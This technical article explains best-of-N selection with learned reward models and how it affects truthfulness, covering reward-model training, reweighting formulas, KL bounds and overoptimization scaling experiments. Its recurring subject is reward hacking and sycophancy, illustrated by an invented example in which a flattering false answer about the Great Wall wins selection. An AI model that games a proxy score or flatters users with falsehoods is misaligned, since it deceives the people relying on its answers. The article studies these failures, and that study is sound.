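# Best-of-N selection with a learned reward model and its effect on the truthfulness of language model answers

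## What is best-of-N selection, and what does its score stand in for?

Best-of-N selection is a method for getting better answers out of a language model without retraining it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds an answer by randomly sampling one fragment of text after another, so asking the same question twice will usually produce two different answers. In best-of-N selection, the model generates N answers to one question, a second program called the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used and report that the main criticism of it is that it invites reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of by being better.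 The difficulty is that a reward model usually learns to score answers from people's choices between them, and people do not always choose the true one.

### The procedure, with an example

Whoever runs the procedure has two settings to fix. One is N. The other is the temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from its likeliest next fragment. At temperature zero it takes the likeliest fragment every time, the N answers come out practically identical, and there is nothing to choose between. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built a question-answering system that could browse the web; they settled on a temperature of 0.8 after having people judge the results, and drew 4, 16 or 64 answers depending on the size of the model. The steps are then:

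1. Sample N answers (the candidates) independently from the language model (the base model), all to the same prompt.
2. Score each candidate with the reward model, which takes in the prompt and the candidate together.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $\pi$ for the base model and $r$ for the reward model:

$$y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x), \qquad i^{*}=\arg\max_{i} \; r(x,y_i), \qquad \text{return } y_{i^{*}}.$$

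Best-of-N selection doesn't change the base model's parameters or require access to them. This matters commercially because many companies rent a model through an interface and cannot alter it, as Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. Their example is a car maker that wants to use its customers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant bought from another company. A larger N raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, but generating each extra candidate takes more computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) addresses this trade-off.

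Suppose a user writes, "I've always told my kids you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. That's right, isn't it?" With N = 4, the base model might produce the candidates below. The candidates and their scores are invented.

| Draw | Candidate | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "No. From the Moon you could cover the whole Earth with your thumb, and no building on it is visible to the naked eye." | Yes | 1.6 |
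| 2 | "No." | Yes | 0.2 |
| 3 | "It depends on the weather and on how good your eyesight is." | No | −0.5 |
| 4 | "Yes, and what a lovely thing to share with your kids! The Wall is so long that astronauts could pick it out from the lunar surface." | No | 2.3 |

The procedure returns candidate 4 because it has the highest score. The sampling was fair, and the selection worked as designed. If the sampling had stopped at three draws, the user would have received the correct explanation.

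### Where the score comes from

To train a reward model, developers show people (labellers) two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries. Nakano and colleagues collected around 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained on about 16,000 of them. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

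The link between the number and the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, gives

$$P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{e^{r(x,y_i)}+e^{r(x,y_j)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

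Candidate 4 scores 0.7 higher than candidate 1, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. The invented scores therefore predict that a labeller shown these two answers would pick the flattering but false one about two times in three.

Training adjusts the reward model until its forecasts fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the labeller had picked candidate 1 over candidate 4, the penalty at the current scores would be 1.10, and training would move the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. If the labeller had picked candidate 4, the penalty would be only 0.40, and training would widen the gap. The truth of an answer affects training only through the labeller's choice.

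The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to all four scores in the table changes none of the forecasts or training penalties. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), makes this point. A statistical survey with the same title by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) puts it in terms of identifiability, meaning that comparison data can determine only relative scores. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant could also differ from one prompt to the next without changing the data. A score of 2.3 on the Great Wall question therefore need not mean the same thing as a 2.3 on a question about tax law. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but that is a convention for reading the scale.

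This is mostly harmless for best-of-N selection, which only ranks answers to the same prompt. But it also means that the score has no natural pass mark. If all four candidates are false, one of them still ranks first, and its score may not show that it is false.

### The proxy and the thing itself

The proxy score is the number the reward model gives an answer, and it stands in for the answer's true quality. Liu and colleagues write the true utility of an answer as the learned score plus an error term, $u(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)+\varepsilon(x,y)$, and observe that a small average error is not enough. Selection picks the answer with the highest $\hat r$, so the error on that particular answer matters most. On a set of school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the proxy score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall.

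Some of the error comes from the labels. Nakano and colleagues asked labellers to judge answers for factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, but used only the final overall verdict for training. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison that illustrates what this leaves out. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which is more up to date but also longer, more polite and more careful in tone. The label does not record which of these qualities decided the comparison, so a reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of such cases.

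Labellers also disagree. In the summarisation project, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The reward model adds its own errors. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The same model did respond to meaning, though. It scored the original above a version with the participants' roles reversed in 97.2% of cases.

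True quality, as a hidden quantity behind people's preferences, may be the wrong thing to measure. Sriraman and Block doubt that expected true reward is meaningful in many practical settings, so they measure the win rate instead, which is how often the selected answer beats a rival in a direct comparison. They prove that properly tuned best-of-N selection is optimal by this measure, under mild conditions on the base model and the reward model. This result is less reassuring about truthfulness, because if labellers prefer candidate 4 to candidate 1, returning candidate 4 counts as a win whether or not it is true.

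### Truthfulness and its neighbours

Here, truthfulness means the degree to which the statements in an answer are true, regardless of what led the model to make them. A truthful answer can still be useless. For example, TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. By the same standard, candidate 2's bare "No" is as truthful as candidate 1's full explanation.

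Factual accuracy measures truthfulness as the share of checked claims that pass the check. It can differ from truthfulness when the check misses the claim that matters. An answer might give the Great Wall's length and the dates of the Ming dynasty correctly and then add that astronauts can see the Wall from the Moon. A checker who looks up only the figures will pass it. Accuracy also depends on what the claims are checked against. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate the "accuracy" of a summary by how far its statements appeared in the original post, so a faithful summary of a false post could get full marks.

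A speaker is honest when they say what they believe. For a language model, "belief" is shorthand for whatever its internal workings represent as true, and how well that shorthand fits is debatable. If we accept it, a model that has absorbed the myth about the Wall and repeats it is honest but wrong. A model that has absorbed the myth but answers "No" because its training favoured answers that debunk things is being dishonest, even though its answer is true.

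Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view because the user holds it, even if the view is correct. When a user writes that the Great Wall is *not* visible from the Moon, the reply "You're quite right" is sycophantic if the model would also have agreed with a user who said it was.

Manipulation is changing someone's belief or behaviour by fabrication, misrepresentation or coercion instead of sound reasons. It doesn't require flattery or a false statement. For example, a chatbot that threatens to stop helping the parent until he corrects his children is pressing him towards a true belief that he rejects. An answer can also be false without flattery, dishonesty or manipulation. Candidate 3 is false, but it may be an honest mistake, and it neither agrees with the user nor pressures him.

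### Origins and present uses

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-N selection to test which automatic measures of summary quality stay reliable when optimised. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post, picked the top one by each measure, and asked people to judge the quality of those picks. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they selected by ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they selected by their reward models. They called the technique inefficient but valued it because it is simple and depends only on how a measure ranks the summaries, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect.

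A year later, Nakano and colleagues built best-of-N selection into their system. Labellers preferred the largest model's answers with best-of-64 selection to its answers without selection 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues called the technique rejection sampling, a name Lambert reserves for a different procedure, in which developers then train the model on the selected answers.

The simplest use of best-of-N selection is still to choose answers at run time. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query.

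Developers also use the procedure to choose training data. In Lambert's account of rejection sampling, they typically draw 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and train on either the top candidate for each prompt or the top scorers across all prompts. In his worked example, with five prompts and four candidates each, the second method takes two candidates from one prompt and none from another. This method compares scores between prompts, which comparison data alone do not justify. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) covers two further variants: using the procedure to generate new preference pairs, and training a model to imitate best-of-N output in a single draw, which avoids generating N candidates for each answer. In each of these uses, a false answer that wins the selection becomes training data.

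A third use is testing reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives a reward model one right answer and three wrong ones per prompt, so guessing scores 25%. On the test's section on factual errors, the best of the leading systems it lists picked the accurate answer 87.2% of the time. To see whether test scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers elsewhere, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidates on seven other benchmarks. A reward model's average test score correlated with the quality of its choices at 0.87, and the factual section was the most predictive.

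### What it is not

Majority voting also begins by sampling N answers, but instead of using a reward model, it extracts each answer's conclusion and returns the most frequent one. In the Great Wall example, "No" has two votes, while "Yes" and "It depends" have one each, so voting returns the correct answer, which the reward model failed to do. If the base model usually repeated the myth, voting would return the myth, even if a good reward model might have picked out a rare correct answer. Voting also needs conclusions that can be counted, so it suits arithmetic better than advice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two other selectors, one that relies on the base model's own certainty and another that runs a knockout tournament of pairwise judgements.

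Reinforcement learning uses the same proxy score to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually while subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most of the extra computation happens once, during training (about 320 GPU-days for the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues), and the trained model then needs to generate only one answer per question. Best-of-N selection requires extra computation for every question, and it can only return answers the base model could already write.

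Both methods optimize the same score, so both are exposed to its errors, but their results differ. In the web-browsing system, selection won 68% of comparisons against the untreated model, while reinforcement learning alone won 58%. Adding reinforcement learning to selection brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection benefited from many attempts, each of which could visit different websites, with the reward model judging the results afterward. On summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar quality at the same average score, but that reinforcement learning had moved the model farther from its starting point. They measured this using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has shifted from another.

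## How far does choosing the best of N shift a model's answers?

Best-of-N selection changes how often each answer reaches the user without changing the base model. The size of the change for a given answer depends on N and on where the answer's score ranks among all the answers the base model might have given to the same prompt.

### Reweighting by rank

The reward quantile of an answer, written $U(y)$, is the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores no higher than $y$ does:

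$$U(y)=P_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big).$$

An answer with $U=0.9$ sits at the 90th percentile. Assume for now that no two draws ever tie. A particular answer then wins if it comes up in one of the N draws and the other N − 1 draws all score lower. Each of the others scores lower with probability $U(y)$, and the draws are independent, so all of them do with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. The answer could have come up in any of N positions, which gives

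$$\pi_N(y\mid x)=N\,U(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Selection multiplies an answer's base probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, a result that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove along these lines. The multiplier behaves less simply than one might expect:

| Rank of the answer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
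| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34.0 |

An answer with a median reward score becomes half as common when N = 4 and almost never appears when N = 16. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes more common at first, peaking at about 3.9 times its original frequency when N is 9 or 10. By N = 64, it is about one-twelfth as common as it was without selection, because the sample nearly always contains a higher-scoring answer. The share of answers that become more common shrinks from the top 37% at N = 4 to the top 17% at N = 16 and the top 6% at N = 64.

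Since $U$ cannot exceed 1, the multiplier cannot exceed N, which limits both the harm and the benefit. If the base model makes a particular false claim once in 10,000 answers, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it.

### The win rate

Without ties, the quantiles of the base model's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. After selection they have density $N u^{N-1}$, which is the density of the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. Its average is

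$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is also the win rate of the selected answer against one fresh sample, because $U(y)$ is the chance that a fresh sample scores lower than $y$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives it without the integral. If we draw N + 1 answers and set one aside as the rival, the highest scorer is equally likely to be any of them, so the best of the other N beats the rival N times out of N + 1.

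According to the reward model's scores, the best of 64 answers should beat an unselected answer 98.5% of the time. When people judged answers from Nakano and colleagues' largest model, the best-of-64 answer won 68% of the time. Part of the gap arises because labellers disagree with one another, and the rest because the reward model's scores don't always match what the labellers wanted.

### The KL divergence

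KL divergence measures the shift over all answers at once. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)=E_{y\sim\pi_N}\big[\log N+(N-1)\log U(y)\big].$$

Under the density $N u^{N-1}$ the average of $\log U$ is $-1/N$, so the whole expression comes to

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

At N = 16, the formula with natural logarithms gives 1.835 nats, so a selected answer is on average (geometric mean) about six times more likely under best-of-16 selection than under the base model.

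Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound when the outputs are discrete, as text is. The base model can then produce the same answer twice, and the extra draw changes nothing. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-N}$, and the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The table compares the actual divergence with the formula.

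| N | Win rate, at most | KL in nats, at most | KL with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.175 | 0.693 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.549 | 0.693 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.932 | 0.693 |

The formula's error depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. If no single text has more than a one-in-a-million chance, as is probably true for most requests for a paragraph or more, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. But some answers to "What is the capital of France?" are more likely than that, and on this question, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around N = 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment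 In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound in a different way that also covers continuous outputs such as images.

The formula errs only by overestimating, so published comparisons that use it overstate how far selection moves a model. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true trade-off between win rate and drift is at least as good as those comparisons show.

After the first few draws, each doubling of N doubles the computation and adds about 0.69 nats to the shift. Nats measure only the size of the shift, so a shift of 1.8 nats could be entirely toward longer answers, politer ones, or truer ones.

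### What happens to any other feature

To find the direction, pick a feature $g(y)$ of an answer: its length, say, or 1 if it mentions a date and 0 if it does not. Multiplying each answer's probability by $N\,U^{N-1}$ makes the average of $g$ after selection equal to $N\,E[g\,U^{N-1}]$, where the expectation is over the base model's answers. Because the quantiles spread evenly, $E[U^{N-1}]=1/N$, and the average of $g$ before selection is therefore $N\,E[g]\,E[U^{N-1}]$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

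$$E_{\pi_N}[g]-E_{\pi}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big).$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Selection therefore makes a feature more common if the base model's highest-scoring answers have it more often than its other answers do, and less common if they have it less often. The feature itself need not affect the reward model's score. For example, dates become more frequent under selection if answers with dates score highest for some other reason.

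The right-hand side involves only the base model, so anyone with a large batch of scored samples can estimate how selection would change a feature at N = 4 or N = 64 without running the selection. Shapira and colleagues state the identity in this form and apply it to agreement with a user's false belief.

As N grows, the weight $U^{N-1}$ becomes more concentrated on the highest-scoring answers. At N = 2 the weight is $U$, so answers throughout the ranking contribute. At N = 64 it is $U^{63}$, which is about 0.53 at the 99th percentile and 0.001 at the 90th. If 60% of the top-scoring tenth of answers have some feature and 20% of the rest do, then 24% of all answers have it. Selection raises that share to 34% at N = 4, 53% at N = 16 and 60% at N = 64, where it levels off because nearly every selected answer comes from the top tenth.

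A feature can also become more common and then rarer as N grows. Suppose three answers in ten advise the reader to check a recent source, and all of these score between the 60th and the 90th percentile. Giving the advice then correlates positively with ranking highly. Best-of-4 raises the share of answers with the advice from 30% to 53%, but best-of-16 lowers it to 19%, and best-of-64 to about 0.1%. Someone who relied on a test at small N, or on the correlation over the whole range of scores, would wrongly expect the advice to be more common at large N.

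### How reinforcement learning reweights

With its usual penalty for drift written as a KL divergence, reinforcement learning against the same reward model aims for

$$\max_{q}\;E_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes. This objective equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big)$, with

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=E_\pi\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

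Only the second term depends on $q$, and it vanishes when $q=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching identity for $\pi_\beta$, in which the average of $g$ changes by $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g,e^{\beta r})/Z$. Both methods therefore work by reweighting answers, but best-of-N uses a power of their rank and $\pi_\beta$ uses an exponential of their score. The best-of-N identity describes the actual procedure, whereas training only approaches $\pi_\beta$.

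In the Great Wall example, the flattering false answer outscored the correct explanation by 0.7. With $\beta=1$, the exponential rule multiplies the odds of the false answer against the correct one by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. If all the reward model's scores were twice as large, the factor would be about 4. Doubling the scores has no effect on best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the answers rank. If the false answer were at the 99th percentile and the correct one at the 95th, selection would multiply these odds by 1.9 at N = 16 and by 13 at N = 64.

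The methods also differ in how they treat an unusually high score. Under the exponential rule with $\beta=1$, an answer that scores 12 gets about 60,000 times the weight of an answer that scores 1. Best-of-16 multiplies the higher-scoring answer's original probability by at most 16.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the two rules coincide exactly if and only if the scores have a maximum $b$ and become exponentially rarer below it, so that $U=e^{\beta(r-b)/(N-1)}$. Raising this to the power N − 1 gives $e^{\beta(r-b)}$, which is the exponential weight up to a constant. Nothing in reward-model training pushes scores towards this distribution.

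A broader equivalence between best-of-N and reinforcement learning holds for very long answers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the two methods reach the same average score per token (tokens are the fragments of text that a model emits one by one) in the limit if N equals $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the KL divergence allowed to reinforcement learning. They also prove that any method that nearly matches the optimum's score within the same KL allowance must have nearly the same distribution over answers as the optimum. To prove the first result, they assume that the model picks each token independently of the ones before, and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on a fixed stretch of preceding text, but still need the score to split into local pieces. Truthfulness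 does not split this way, because one "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole paragraph.

The number of draws is a bigger obstacle in practice. If a 200-token answer is allowed 0.05 nats of drift per token, the theorem requires $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, candidates. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that best-of-N selection need not approximate the exponential rule at the values of N that people use.

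*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows under strong assumptions that selection resembles an exponential rule whose strength $\beta$ grows roughly with the square root of log N. By this rough estimate, going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the strength by only about 40%. This fits the experiments that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews, in which the reward gained by either method grew with the square root of the KL divergence. That paper also studies a softened rule that picks randomly among the N candidates, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance.

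### What the candidates have to supply

Selection multiplies each answer's base probability by some factor, so it cannot return an answer that the base model never writes. If the base model writes the correct answer only rarely, N has to be large. A correct answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears among 64 candidates only 6% of the time, and it takes 693 draws before it is more likely than not to appear. Sriraman and Block build their analysis around this dependence on how much probability the base model puts on good answers. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, measure it with a quantity called coverage. The optimum of reinforcement learning starts from the same base probabilities, so it cannot produce an answer with zero base probability either, but a large $\beta$ can make a rare answer common without hundreds of draws for every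 question.

Selection also needs the candidates to differ. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, with base probability $p$, the identity becomes

$$N\,p(1-p)\Big(E\big[U^{N-1}\mid g=1\big]-E\big[U^{N-1}\mid g=0\big]\Big).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the base model is evenly split and 0.0099 when it gives the same verdict 99 times in 100. At $p=0$ or $p=1$ the factor is zero, and selection cannot change the verdict. If the base model nearly always gives the same verdict about the Great Wall, selection has almost no room to change it, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

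The gain in score is also smaller when the candidates' scores are close together. If the scores on a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Best-of-16 therefore raises the score by about 1.8 points if the standard deviation is 1, but by only about 0.35 if it is 0.2. Selection favors the higher-ranked candidates just as strongly in both cases. Even when the candidates are equally good, the reward model ranks one of them first, and whatever trivial difference decided the order becomes more common in the output.

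### Why a perfect ranker suits selection better than training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no reward model can do better for best-of-N selection than one that ranks every pair of answers correctly. Such a model ranks the truly best of any N candidates first, so selection returns it. Another reward model choosing from the same candidates can at most match that choice. Since this holds for every batch of candidates, it also holds on average. The size of the scores does not matter. Aminian and colleagues make the related point that best-of-N selection remains optimal when the proxy score is any strictly increasing function of true quality.

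Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. It adjusts the model in proportion to how much better one sampled answer scores than another, so if a reward model ranks the answers perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, training changes the model very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the ranking.

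They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a stronger reward model standing in for true quality. One training signal kept the stronger reward model's ranking but compressed its scores into a narrower range. Five ordinary reward models had more widely spaced scores but correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the trained model's own answers. The perfectly accurate signal with compressed scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

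A nearly perfect reward model does not give best-of-N selection the same guarantee as a perfectly accurate one. For example, a reward model might order all answers correctly except for one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of the base model's output and which it ranks above all others. It would still rank about 98% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-4 would return the bad kind 4% of the time, and best-of-64 would return it 47% of the time.

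## Why can answers get worse as N grows?

Answers can get worse as N grows because reward models misrank some answers, and each extra candidate is another chance for an overrated answer to be selected. If the reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, a larger N could only help. Whether quality levels off or falls depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

### The gold-model experiment

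Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to track true quality up to very large N, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, used each one to select the best of N answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter base model, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

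The gold score rose with N at first and later declined. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, which they computed from N with the formula in the previous section, they found that the gain over the base model followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and returns to the base model's level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

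The decline is slow as N grows. If a reward model's curve peaked at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates, using ten times as many would lose only about 6% of the gain. Quality would fall back to the base model's level only when N reached about 24 million.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher score. A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

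One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, selection returned "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 it returned a description of a tornado, and with 30,000 a remark about potholes. The gold model gave these answers 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, so the pothole remark scored higher than "A sponge". The gold model is also learned and makes errors, and the curves measure how far small reward models depart from this larger one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

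### What later experiments added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and looked for the missing formula relating gain to the amount of data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the gain at whichever N worked best. This peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well for that model, at 99.0%, but fitted the two larger ones less well. The returns are small under either form, since the five-hundredfold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

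Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from any method that stays within K nats of the base model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further selection has nothing left to gain from. Since K is close to $\log N-1$ for best-of-N selection, the largest useful N grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theorem accounts for a plateau, however, and not for a decline. To show that a method can come close to the ceiling, they use a proxy score equal to the expected true quality given the labels, and pushing such a score higher can never lower true quality on average.

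The same rise and fall also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, also fits the results of these methods. A quadratic in $d$, the shape found for best-of-N, fits about equally well, so the peak is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

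### When the error is independent of quality

The proxy score can be written as true quality plus error, $r=V+X$. Assume for now that the error X is independent of the quality V. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the answers that score higher. The runner-up's score rises as N grows, so whether answers get worse depends on the true quality of those with very high proxy scores.

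Suppose half of the base model's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). A good answer clears a pass mark of $t$ if its error exceeds $t-1$, while a bad answer needs an error above $t$. How much harder that is for the bad answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare:

- If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a good answer is 17 times as likely as a bad one to clear a mark of 3, and 110 times as likely to clear a mark of 5.
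- If the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the ratio is 2.7 at every mark from 1 up.
- If that chance is $1/x^2$ (for $x$ of at least 1), the ratio is 2.25 at a mark of 3 and only 1.02 at a mark of 100. Errors this large swamp the one-point difference in quality.

The table gives the resulting chance that best-of-N selection returns a good answer.

| N | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
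|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| 16 | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 | 92% | 73% | 58% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 73% | 52% |

The three reward models are nearly indistinguishable at N = 4, so a developer who tested only a handful of candidates could not tell which kind of error their reward model had.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for selecting answers that score above a pass mark, when the reward model's errors are independent of true quality. If the errors thin out faster than any exponential at the extremes, and true quality has no upper limit, raising the pass mark raises average quality without limit. Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. If their tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, average quality returns to the base model's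 average as the pass mark rises (under a mild regularity condition). Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both results also apply to best-of-N selection, because the runner-up's score acts as a pass mark.

Even in the favourable case, the gains slow down. If quality and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, on average half of any increase in the proxy score comes from quality and half from error. The best of 100 candidates then has an average proxy score 3.5 points above the mean and an average quality 1.8 points above it. For the best of 10,000, these figures are 5.4 and 2.7, so a hundred times the computation adds less than one point of quality. Average quality never falls in this case, though, and Gao and colleagues conclude that independent normal error cannot fully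 explain their curves.

To investigate whether real reward model errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none high enough to suggest a dangerous tail, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

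### Why a fall below the base model needs another kind of error

Selection cannot lower average quality if the proxy's error is independent of true quality. The covariance identity from the previous section gives the change in average quality as $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(V,\,U^{N-1})$, where V is true quality and U is the answer's rank by proxy score. Among answers with the same error, better answers have higher scores, and therefore higher ranks and larger $U^{N-1}$, so the covariance within each such group cannot be negative. Because the error is independent of quality, every group has the same average quality, and differences between groups add nothing to the overall covariance. The overall covariance is therefore zero or positive for every N, however heavy the error's tail.

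Even if the reward model's error is independent of the answer, answers can improve and then get worse as N grows, as the power-law column shows, but on average they get no worse than the base model's unselected answers. If selected answers are worse than that, the error must depend on the answer.

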